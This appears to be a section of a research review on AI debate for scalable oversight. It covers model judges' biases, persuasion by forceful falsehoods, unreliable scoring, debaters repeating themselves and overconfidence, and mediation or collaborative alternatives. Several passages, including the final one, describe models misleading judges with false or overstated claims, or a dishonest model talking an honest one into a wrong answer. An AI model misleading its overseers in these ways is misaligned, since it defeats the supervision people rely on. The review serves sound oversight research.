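Order still matters when two advocates argue a difficult case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models argue each side of 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, and other models decide them. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 per cent of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58 per cent with the small GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting. Only a minority of the model judges consistently favoured the first or the second party. Order affected the others less predictably, so running both orders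 will often produce conflicting verdicts.

The people in the detective experiment seemed to favour the first speaker. They were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of order, but each story ran in only one order, and the two stories in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier than the two in which it spoke second. The six model judges chose the first speaker in only 9 of their 24 verdicts on the plain debates, so either people and models differ or something other than order is involved.

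*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) measured how judges respond when one of two answers takes a more assertive tone. With the standard judging procedure, the probability of a verdict for that answer rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Another procedure kept the rise to 2 points or less, so the problem is partly how experimenters ask for the verdict. Emotional language can have the opposite effect. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges often switched away from the better answer after a rewrite made it sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and newer models were no more resistant than older ones. The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, which would be a fair reason to mark them down.

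*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) found that how well models assess an argument depends on its length and on how early it comes in the debate. Giving the models worked examples, or having them reason step by step, reduced the effect of length.

### A forceful falsehood against a plain truth

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One copy of a model explains the correct answer in neutral language. Another argues for a false answer as forcefully and emotionally as it can, for example by insisting that sharks never get cancer because they have a unique immune system. A third copy picks the answer it thinks is correct. Each side gives one answer, with a word limit that ranges from 30 to 300 depending on the condition, and neither can respond to the other.

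The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also wanted to know how sure the judge was, so they weighted each verdict by its confidence, cᵢ:

confidence-weighted persuasion override rate = (sum of cᵢ over the wrong verdicts) / (sum of cᵢ over all verdicts)

The confidence is the judge's own rating from 1 to 5, rescaled so that 4 becomes 0.8, multiplied by the probability that the model assigns to its preferred answer. For example, a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 ≈ 0.74.

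Suppose two judges are each wrong on two questions out of ten, so that both have an override rate of 20 per cent. The first has a confidence of 0.9 when wrong and 0.5 when right, and the second has the reverse:

- first judge: (2 × 0.9) / (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.5) ≈ 31 per cent
- second judge: (2 × 0.5) / (2 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.9) ≈ 12 per cent

If the weighted rate is higher than the plain one, the judge is more confident in its mistakes than in its correct verdicts, and its confidence would be useless for deciding which verdicts to check.

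Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models and found that all of them sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. For most, the weighted rate of these errors was lowest when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. The models were small (3 to 14 billion parameters), and current judges are much stronger.

The measure also counts every wrong verdict as an override, even if the judge would have given the same wrong answer without reading any arguments. This is likely on questions chosen because they invite misconceptions, and better models would not fix it. The experiment has no condition in which the judge answers without reading arguments, and none in which both sides use the same tone, so it can't show how many errors persuasion caused.

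### Out-persuading champion debaters

Talking with a single AI system can change people's opinions substantially. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), members of the public discussed British policy questions by text with either a person or a model. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and earned more if they persuaded more. They shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. The models shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did.

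Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to the quantity of information. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models' advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

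Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. This is a correlation, and the restriction changed both length and speed, so the claims themselves may not be the cause. People were also bad at spotting false claims, as their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

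In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a commentary for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) doubts that the result carries over to the wider world, where persuaders must first get and keep people's attention. This doubt matters less when debate is used for supervision, because reading the arguments is the judges' job.

The more important difference is that each person in these chats heard from only one persuader. If that persuader left out a fact or made one up, nobody had a reason to mention it. In a debate, the opponent does. Experimenters can also use the same model and word limit for both sides, which largely removes any advantage in speed or volume. False claims could still win if they take fewer words to make than to refute, but experimenters can't test this in a chat with one persuader.

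Suttle and Lillis compared how models judge a single argument and how they judge two opposing ones, using the same cases and arguments from the same advocates. GPT-5 nano, on its lowest reasoning setting, reversed its initial decision in 82 per cent of trials when it read only an argument for the other party. GPT-5.1, on a low reasoning setting, did so in 19 per cent. Although the smaller model was easier to persuade with a single argument, it was worse at telling a strong argument from a weak one when it read both sides. The strongest advocate beat the weakest about 63 per cent of the time before GPT-5 nano and 73 per cent before GPT-5.1.

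## Language models as scorers of debate speeches

The evidence about argument quality so far has come from who won each debate and whether the judge found the truth. Researchers can also ask a model to rate an argument directly and compare its rating with people's ratings.

### Fifteen ratings for every speech

Sternlicht and colleagues used 631 opening speeches on 76 topics, which IBM had collected to evaluate Project Debater, a system built to debate people. The speeches average about 600 words. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them aloud, and the rest came from automatic systems. Some of these systems combined arguments written by people, and one was a version of the early language model GPT-2. Fifteen people rated each speech by how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Sternlicht and colleagues gave 23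 models nearly the same instructions.

The researchers measured agreement between models and people in two ways. First, they took pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches and calculated how well their scores matched. They then replaced one person in each pair with a model. The best models matched a person's scores about as well as another person did, and Qwen2.5-72B matched them better than another person did. Second, the researchers compared each model's ranking of all the speeches with the ranking by average human score.

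On both measures, agreement jumped at around 7 billion parameters, and smaller models did poorly. Above that size, a more capable model wasn't always a better judge. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters matched people's scores better than GPT-4o did, and o3, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, did relatively poorly at ranking. Asking for a short justification before the score helped most of the larger models slightly.

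The stronger models gave lower scores than people did, mainly to machine-generated speeches. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human debaters an average of about 4, as people did, but it gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. People may have been too generous to GPT-2. One of its speeches includes a proposal to tax fuels "if the cost of fuel exceeds the cost of fuel", and later a promise that a fuel tax will make fuel cheaper.

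### The same order with different scores

A judge can rank speeches exactly as people do and still disagree with all their scores. Kendall's tau measures agreement in ranking, and weighted kappa measures agreement in scores. In their simplest forms they are:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

weighted kappa = 1 − (average gap between the two scores) / (average gap if the scores were paired at random)

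Suppose people and two judges rate three speeches.

| | People | Strict judge | Erratic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Speech B | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Speech C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Tau | | 1 | 0.33 |
| Average gap from people's scores | | 2 | 0.67 |
| Average gap with random pairing | | 2 | 0.89 |
| Weighted kappa | | 0 | 0.25 |

The strict judge ranks the speeches correctly, but its kappa is zero because its scores are no closer to people's than if they were paired at random. The erratic judge ranks A and B in the wrong order but has a higher kappa. Sternlicht and colleagues found a real case of this. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa than the 70B version because its scores were spread more like people's, but it was worse at ranking.

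Ranking matters more than the exact scores for choosing the winner of a debate, since a judge that marks both sides down equally still picks the same winner. The scores themselves matter if they serve as a training reward or if an argument has to reach a pass mark.

Ranking was also fairly easy on this dataset because the speeches range from GPT-2's to those of expert debaters. Speeches by two copies of one model would differ much less in quality. Opening speeches also don't respond to an opponent, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether models can recognise a good rebuttal.

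Five of the best judges also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. Nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches. The comparison was also uneven because GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary, while the transcripts of the human speeches kept their false starts and filler words. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that style may explain part of the difference in ratings.

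### Persuasive debaters, unreliable markers

Models agreed with people much less when assessing debates argument by argument. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) collected 51 written debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. In most, the models followed extra rules about when to question, challenge or concede.

The models were fairly persuasive. Of the people who debated a model under these rules, 11 per cent said they had changed their minds. Another fifteen people listened to audio of the debates. The five who didn't know AI was involved changed their position 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for the ten who did. With such small groups, the difference may come from the individuals rather than from whether they knew about the AI.

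Five professional annotators then picked out the arguments in each debate. They recorded whether each argument gave reasons, whether the reasons were consistent and relevant, and whether it answered counterarguments. They also scored each argument's strength from −2 to 2 and chose a winner. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 did the same task with the same rubric. The annotators agreed closely with each other about the arguments (weighted kappa 0.86) but much less about the winner (0.41).

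The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question, and averaged 0.3 at best. de Wynter and Yuan describe this as near chance, which fits the weakest results but not GPT-4o's 0.6 on whether reasons were consistent and relevant. Some of the disagreement was on the basic question of whether an argument had reasons to support it. People usually found that it did, while the models' most common answer was that it had none.

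The models' strength scores also often did not match the winner they chose. When de Wynter and Yuan added up each debater's scores, they found that people had given their chosen winner the higher total 73 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 55 per cent for models. Individual models ranged from 35 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 71 per cent for Phi-3.5.

A judge's verdict can reasonably differ from their argument scores. Three fair arguments worth 1 point each outscore a single decisive argument worth 2, but a judge might reasonably prefer the decisive one. People also called 24 per cent of the debates draws, while the models almost never did. But these points don't easily explain why the verdicts of DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini matched their scores only about half as often as those of people using the same rubric. These two models seem not to have based their choice of winner on their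 own assessment of the arguments. If so, asking a judge to score each argument before giving a verdict won't necessarily make the verdict depend on the scores.

This study and the one by Sternlicht and colleagues both used GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the choice of models can't fully explain the different results. Models may be better at judging a speech as a whole than at answering specific questions about its arguments. Kappa also tends to be low when most arguments get the same label, because two raters would then often agree by chance.

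### Arguing against one's own belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, that models persuade better when defending their own beliefs but get higher quality ratings when arguing against them. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and contested opinions, repeating and rewording each question. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded, and treated each model's answer as its belief. The models then debated each other, each arguing both sides.

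For persuasiveness, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winner of each debate, and the advantage appeared in the Elo ratings of all four models.

To assess quality, GPT-5-chat compared arguments that a debating model had made for and against its own belief on the same question, without being told which was which. GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments against the debating model's belief. Those arguments also tended to use more evidence and attack the opponent more.

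Carro and colleagues suggest that models may need more elaborate arguments to defend a position they don't hold, as people do when they lie. They also think the Elo result supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's own opinions offer a simpler explanation. In debates on the same question, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same position about 85 per cent of the time, whichever model defended it. If the judge shared most of the debaters' beliefs, a model defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's too, and could win with the worse argument.

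The two results may also differ because GPT-5-chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku have different preferences. Running both models on both tasks would test this. No people judged the debates or rated the arguments, so we don't know whether people would share either preference.

### Judges that agree with each other

Touché, an annual series of research competitions on argumentation, included a debate task in 2025 (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Touché 2025*). Each system had to argue against a simulated user, basing its replies on arguments retrieved from a large collection. Human experts labelled the replies in 20 debates on four criteria. One criterion, "Quality", was whether the reply could be deduced from the retrieved arguments. The two teams that took part also entered model judges, which tried to reproduce the experts' labels.

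None of the 13 submitted judges beat a baseline that answered yes to everything. The baseline had an average F1 score of 0.67, and the best judge had 0.64. F1 is kind to such a baseline when most answers are yes, but only 24 per cent of the replies met the Quality criterion. On that criterion, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.18, from which one can work out how it treated unsupported replies:

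1. It approved 0.66 × 24 ≈ 16 of every 100 replies correctly.
2. Since only 18 per cent of its approvals were correct, it approved about 16 / 0.18 ≈ 88 replies in total.
3. The other 72 approvals went to the 76 unsupported replies, so it approved about 95 per cent of those.

It was therefore more likely to approve an unsupported reply than a supported one.

Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, reanalysed the results, including those of six judges their team had entered. These judges agreed strongly with each other, especially when they came from the same company. The scores of the two Claude models had an average correlation of 0.84, and those of the two GPT models 0.77. But this agreement did not reliably predict the experts' labels, and the largest discrepancy was on Quality. Models that agree may be making the same error, so their agreement shouldn't count as several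 independent opinions.

The judge's prompt explains the failure on Quality. The version that Miyaguchi and Johnston print includes the topic and the two sides' arguments but not the retrieved arguments, so the judge could assess whether a reply sounded plausible, but not whether the retrieved arguments supported it. A simple debating system that repeated a retrieved argument word for word met the Quality criterion every time. The winning system, based on GPT-4.1, met it 17 per cent of the time, but the model judges gave it higher average scores, probably because they rewarded fluent detail that went beyond the sources.

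The result shows what can happen when a judge has to assess whether a source supports a claim but can't see the source, as in a hidden-passage debate without verified quotations. Models may still be able to check support when they have the evidence.

In another case, a simulated user argued that the Earth is round, and the system, which was supposed to disagree, offered more evidence that it is round. All six judges approved this reply on all four criteria, even though one criterion required the reply to oppose the user. This error had nothing to do with missing evidence. The experts rejected the reply on all four criteria, which seems too harsh, since one criterion was clarity and the reply was clear enough. The official labels are therefore open to dispute as well.

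### How much people agree

Comparing models with people assumes that people agree on what a good argument is. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, only slightly more than chance. Both ranked GPT-5.1's arguments first overall, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently found GPT-4o the weakest advocate, but neither graduate did.

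*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports similar disagreement. Two people agreed on which argument was more persuasive 56 per cent of the time. On average, 65 per cent of people sided with the majority, while a model judge did so 72 per cent of the time. The 65 per cent figure is the fairer comparison with the model, because a majority vote removes some of the individual differences. So a model can predict the majority view better than a typical person does, even when that majority is narrow.

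Researchers can avoid ratings by changing the support for an argument in a known way. Suttle and Lillis had copies of the same model argue against each other, and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won between 51 and 68 per cent of the time across all eight combinations of two advocate models and four judge models. Only one of the eight results was significant by itself, but it's unlikely that all eight would favour the same copy by chance. The judges therefore seem to respond to legal substance, though not strongly.

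### What newer models repeat

Nobody appears to have repeated the four main studies in this section with 2026 models. The final version of *The Thin Line* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2026) still concludes that models can't show an understanding of argument quality, but the models named in the 2025 version are now old. Miyaguchi and Johnston reanalysed existing scores from 2025, and CLEF's *Touché* page for 2026 lists no debate task.

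The closest test with newer models is of legal reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 analysed free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three different prompts. Three law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated how thorough each step of its analysis was, compared with the court's reasoning.

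The judges and the students ranked the three prompts in the same order but gave different scores, and the judges agreed with each other more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09). Both patterns had also appeared in the earlier results. Unlike the stronger models that scored debate speeches, though, these judges were not consistently harsher than people. On thoroughness, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave almost the same average scores as the students.

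Each judge's scores had only a weak correlation with the students' average, between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent but are not a valid substitute for people. The students' own disagreement makes this less certain, because no judge can correlate strongly with an average that is mostly noise. If alpha is treated as the share of variation that the students' ratings have in common, and their individual errors are independent, a rough ceiling is:

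reliability of the three students' average = (3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

highest correlation to expect = √0.23 ≈ 0.48

GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about two thirds of that ceiling, so the model may be a better judge than it looks from the raw figure. The students' alpha is low partly because nearly all their scores were 4 or 5. Their scores were within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time.

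Raina and colleagues also checked whether better reasoning went with correct predictions of the court's decision. The students gave analyses with correct predictions an average thoroughness score of 4.27, and those with wrong predictions 4.20. The correlation was 0.08, which could easily be chance. With only 60 analyses and such similar scores, the study could have missed a modest link. GPT-5.4 also predicted a violation so often that its accuracy was barely better than always predicting one, so a correct prediction was little evidence of good reasoning.

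## Debaters that repeat themselves and do not answer each other

A judge can pick the right answer even when neither debater answered the other, though the case for debate assumes that each exposes the other's errors. Win rates and judge accuracy don't show whether debaters responded to each other, so researchers have to measure that in the speeches themselves. Debaters' failure to answer each other might help explain why rebuttals added nothing when models judged code.

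### Old claims in new words

In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debate 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship. Each side had two models, and each debate had eight turns of four or five sentences. The models debated every motion in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish.

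Matching words would miss many repeated arguments, because a debater can make an old point in a new sentence. Lai compared meanings instead:

1. Another model splits each turn into one to four arguments and extracts the claim each one makes.
2. An embedding model converts every claim into a list of numbers, with similar lists for claims that have similar meanings.
3. A program compares each claim with all claims from earlier turns and keeps the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists match exactly.
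4. The turn's score is the average over its claims:

similarity of a turn = (sum of each claim's highest similarity to an earlier claim) / (number of claims in the turn)

In one English debate, GPT-5.5 argued that the quality of art "can be assessed objectively". Two turns later its teammate DeepSeek argued that it "can be evaluated objectively". The similarity of these claims was 0.997.

The average score was 0.66 in English, 0.71 in Chinese and about 0.64 to 0.65 in the other languages. Such scores don't measure how much repetition there was, so annotators also compared 200 pairs of earlier and later claims in English and Chinese. After the pairs were weighted to represent all the debates, about 55 per cent of later claims in both languages repeated or extended an earlier claim at least in part. About 21 per cent in English and 17 per cent in Chinese repeated an earlier claim in substance.

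The automatic score matched the annotators' labels poorly on individual cases, with a rank correlation of only 0.20. One reason is that a good rebuttal has to mention the claim it attacks, so it can look like a repetition. Lai had a model label 200 pairs from the most similar tenth, and it classed 28.5 per cent as redundant restatements, 35 per cent as rebuttals and 36.5 per cent as refinements.

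Those labels change the comparison between languages. Chinese claims were more than twice as likely as English ones to be in the most similar tenth, but fewer of them were redundant:

- English: 6.3 per cent of claims × 40 per cent redundant ≈ 2.5 per cent
- Chinese: 13.7 per cent of claims × 17 per cent redundant ≈ 2.3 per cent

If the labels are right, close restatements were about equally common in the two languages, and the additional similarity in Chinese came from debaters who rebutted or developed earlier points. But Lai checked only 20 of the labels by hand. Much of the difference in similarity also disappeared when Lai translated the Chinese debates into English, so the embedding model may treat the two languages differently.

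Lai then told debaters to introduce at least one new argument, example, mechanism, effect or trade-off in every turn. Similarity fell slightly in all six languages, including from 0.66 to 0.64 in English and from 0.71 to 0.69 in Chinese. On ten of the motions, Lai also tried a stronger novelty prompt and a direct-clash prompt, which told debaters to find the most important unresolved disagreement and say something new about it. Both prompts lowered similarity in English and Chinese, as measured by the main embedding model, but neither closed the gap between the languages.

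Gemini 3.5 Flash, which hadn't taken part in the debates, rated the ones with the standard prompt and the first novelty prompt on a ten-point scale. The novelty prompt raised scores for how far the arguments developed by 0.9 points in English and 1.0 in Chinese. It raised scores for engagement with the other side by 0.7 points in English but hardly changed them in Chinese, so new material doesn't guarantee better answers to the opponent. Speeches written with the novelty prompt were also about a quarter longer in English and nearly a third longer in Chinese, which may have affected the ratings. Lai didn't have the debates with the direct-clash prompt rated, so we don't know whether that prompt made debaters engage more with each other.

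Models without assigned positions also add little in later rounds. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of GPT-5.5 discuss whether a text supported a claim. The median second-round argument was 0.068 away from something in the first round, where 0 means no difference in meaning. But on one dataset, panels that could read the full earlier discussion were right 83.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.8 per cent when it was hidden. Reading earlier arguments can apparently help a model even when its reply adds little.

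### Measuring who moves towards whom

*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of the exchange itself. Models played either American senators or people with an interest in Miami city planning, and discussed policy statements for up to five rounds. In each round, each model gave a stance from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and explained it. A model judge scored the quality of each explanation, q, from 0 to 1.

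**Engagement** is the average change in stance, weighted by the quality of the explanation. With A participants and T rounds:

engagement = (sum of q × size of the change in stance) / (A × (T − 1))

**Responsiveness** concerns the direction of the change. A participant responds if its new stance is closer to the others' previous average than its old stance was:

|new stance − others' previous average| < |old stance − others' previous average|

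These responses too are weighted by q.

**Influence** goes to a participant whenever somebody else moves closer to its previous stance. Each such move counts for the mover's q. If pₐ is participant a's share of all influence, then

influence asymmetry = 1 − H / log A, where H = −(sum of pₐ × log pₐ)

The result is 0 when everyone has equal influence and 1 when one participant has all of it.

**Balance** is meant to detect premature convergence. Disagreement in a round is the standard deviation of the stances:

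balance = (1 − largest fall in one round / total fall) × (1 − reversals / (T − 2))

A reversal is a change from falling to rising disagreement, or the other way round. Balance is low if most of the disagreement disappears in a single round. But the formula also gives a perfect score of 1 to a debate in which no debater ever changes position, so balance has to be read together with engagement.

### A short exchange, annotated

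Suppose three people discuss whether to close a shopping street to cars. Asha strongly agrees (2), because shops in another town took in more money after a similar change. Ben and Chloe disagree (−1 each), Ben because of deliveries and Chloe because many customers drive in from villages. The table shows a second round with scores for quality and similarity, all invented.

| What they do | Stance | q | q × change | Moves towards the others? | Similarity to an earlier claim |
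|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha repeats that closing the street will bring in more money | 2 → 2 | 0.2 | 0 | No | 0.95 |
| Ben remarks that Asha sounds very sure, and becomes neutral | −1 → 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Chloe points out that the other town has a tram, so its shops' higher takings prove little here | −1 → −1 | 0.9 | 0 | No | 0.80 |

Engagement is 0.3 / 3 = 0.1. Ben is the only one who counts as responsive, because his distance from the others' average of 0.5 fell from 1.5 to 0.5. Only his move counts towards influence, so Asha has all the influence and the asymmetry is 1. If Ben and Chloe both adopt Asha's view in a third round, disagreement falls from 1.41 to 1.25 and then to 0. Balance is then 1 − 1.25/1.41, or about 0.12.

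The measures correctly flag a discussion dominated by one confident speaker, but they don't detect that only Chloe answered an argument. Weighting by q reduces Ben's credit for giving in without a reason, but it gives Chloe no credit for a good reply that leaves her stance unchanged. Her similarity score is also fairly high because she discusses the same evidence as Asha.

The engagement and responsiveness measures are of limited use for debates before a judge. When debaters are assigned positions, their stances never change, so both measures are zero however well the debaters answer each other. To measure how well they answer, one would have to record which objections each debater answered and whether the answers addressed the point.

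### Agreement with people and with model judges

To test the measures, Pitre and colleagues showed annotators 60 pairs of debates on each subject and asked which debate in each pair was better. The table shows how often each measure matched the majority's choice, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance. The ranges cover groups of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and mixed groups.

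| Signal | City planning | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 53–57% | 51–55% |
| Model judge's score | 58–63% | 56–60% |
| Engagement | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Responsiveness | 69–73% | 67–71% |
| Balance | 66–73% | 64–71% |
| Low influence asymmetry | 70–76% | 65–70% |
| All four process measures | 72–75% | 70–74% |

Consensus among the models was hardly better than chance as a sign of a good discussion. The process measures did better than the model judge, but the test favoured them because annotators had instructions to consider engagement, responsiveness, fair influence and coherence, which are close to what the measures calculate. The measures also depend on a model judge for q, so they aren't an independent alternative to one. With 60 pairs, a result of 70 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of about 57 to 80 per cent.

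Pitre and colleagues also gave groups 100 multiple-choice questions with known answers. The combined process measures had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.57 with correctness, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for the model judge's score. When most of the group began with a wrong answer, 74 per cent of debates with high process scores ended with the right one, compared with 40 per cent of those with low scores. Part of this may come from q, because a model judge that knows the answer may give higher marks to explanations that reach it. Accuracy also stopped rising, and sometimes fell, at the highest process scores.

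### Both sides expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested whether debaters that keep their assigned position still notice when a debate is going badly. Ten models took part in three-round debates on six policy motions. In the second round, debaters had to quote a claim from their opponent before answering it. After each speech, the model that gave it privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning.

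Only one side can win, so over many debates the bets of well-calibrated debaters should average 50.

| Debaters | Average first bet | Average last bet | Both sides finish above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% of debates |
| Copies of one model, told they are equally capable | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies of one model, told their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |

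Human college debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, estimating their chances of winning at 65 per cent on average, but their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

Each model bet before it saw its opponent's speech from the same round, so its own latest points were still unanswered. This complicates the bets, but a calibrated debater would allow for the coming reply. The result also doesn't depend on who won, which matters because the model judges in this study often disagreed with each other and with themselves. Prasad and Nguyen also asked debaters to consider why the opponent might win. With that prompt, average confidence rose only from 67.0 to 70.1.

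The models in that study are from 2025 or earlier, but GPT-5.5 showed a related weakness in Ji's panels. An agent's second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with its first-round confidence but at only 0.10 with whether it was right.

Debaters do sometimes respond to each other. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), where two models debate questions about cause and effect, models sometimes switched answers, more often when the opponent was confident, and then tended to become surer of the new answer. In 577 cases, debate corrected a first speaker that had been over 90 per cent confident in a wrong answer. But a model that defended its answer lost no confidence after criticism, so these models seem to update by changing sides more than by becoming less sure. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes training models to state calibrated confidence and to take account of each other's confidence when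 they revise an answer.

### Looking for the crux

Some researchers think the contest itself is the problem, because a debater who must win has little reason to admit a good point. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replace it with a procedure borrowed from human mediation:

1. Two models, called consultants, answer a question separately and explain their reasoning. If they disagree, the discussion begins.
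2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise, step or smaller question that causes the disagreement. In a chemistry problem, for example, it might be whether the reaction takes place in water.
3. Each reconsiders its confidence in the two answers, then either keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns.
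5. A weaker model reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 difficult questions where exactly one of the two consultants started with the right answer. In double consultancy, the judge read two independent sets of arguments. In the comparison debates, both consultants had to keep their first answers. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
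|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The 13-point lead over debate is less impressive than it looks, because judges scored slightly under 50 per cent after a debate. One of the two answers was always right, so they would have done slightly better by tossing a coin. Disagreement Resolution beat double consultancy by only five points on average, and with GPT-4o and Claude it did worse. Adopting the stronger consultant's first answer would have been slightly more accurate overall.

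A further test gives better evidence that the discussion helped. Jiang and colleagues reduced the set of questions so that each consultant started out right about half the time, so always trusting the same one would score about 50 per cent. Across their twelve results, Disagreement Resolution averaged about 59 per cent and debate about 42 per cent. The consultants in Disagreement Resolution therefore moved towards the truth more often than away from it.

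In practice the consultants decided the answer, although Jiang and colleagues describe the judge as a verifier. The consultants agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini as judge accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Over a third of its final answers were wrong, and in nearly all of these cases both consultants had agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap.

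Looking for the crux didn't always help a consultant tell which answer was right. From the published frequencies, GPT-4o abandoned its answer in 86 per cent of turns when the answer was correct and 87 per cent when it was wrong. Kimi K2 distinguished between them better, abandoning correct answers in 27 per cent of turns and wrong ones in 48 per cent. In tests with GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, the weakest judges did better with Disagreement Resolution, while stronger judges did about three or four points better with debate.

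### Collaborating without having to agree

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that doesn't push debaters towards agreement. Two different models give their views on whether a piece of AI-written work contains an error. Each then tries to supply evidence the other has missed, accepts the other's correct points, and looks for weaknesses in both models' claims. They support their claims with quotations that a program checks word for word, and state how confident they are. A judge reads the full discussion, including any disagreement that remains.

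The potential gain is large, because different models make different mistakes. A judge who always sided with the correct model would have made 18 to 77 per cent fewer errors than the better model working alone, depending on the pair and the task. But on four of six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better single model on F2, a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to finding every error. Collaborative debate was the only procedure in this test that scored higher on average than the better single model.

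Chen and colleagues found that competing debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, such as calling acceptable work "fundamentally flawed". Models told to reach a consensus instead often copied each other's arguments almost word for word. Collaborative debate reduced all three problems.

They also offer a theoretical argument based on cheap talk, the game theorist's term for messages that can be sent without penalty. A contest can have an equilibrium in which the debaters' messages carry no information about the truth, so the debate doesn't help the judge. Collaborative debaters are defined as being rewarded for giving the judge information about the correct answer, so it isn't surprising that they do better. The proof also compares the worst equilibrium of the competitive game with the best equilibrium of the collaborative one. A quotation or a failing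 test input isn't merely cheap talk if the judge can check it.

The main objection to both proposals is that they assume the good behavior that supervision is supposed to secure. Jiang and colleagues say they expect consultants to follow instructions and reason reliably, and they argue that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat both debate and Disagreement Resolution. But in a debate, the judge at least hears the other case, because the honest side has to keep objecting. In Disagreement Resolution, if a dishonest model talks an honest one into a false answer, the judge sees two experts agree and, on the evidence above, accepts that answer. Jiang and colleagues leave tests with assigned positions to future work, so nobody has yet measured how well Disagreement Resolution works when a consultant tries to mislead.

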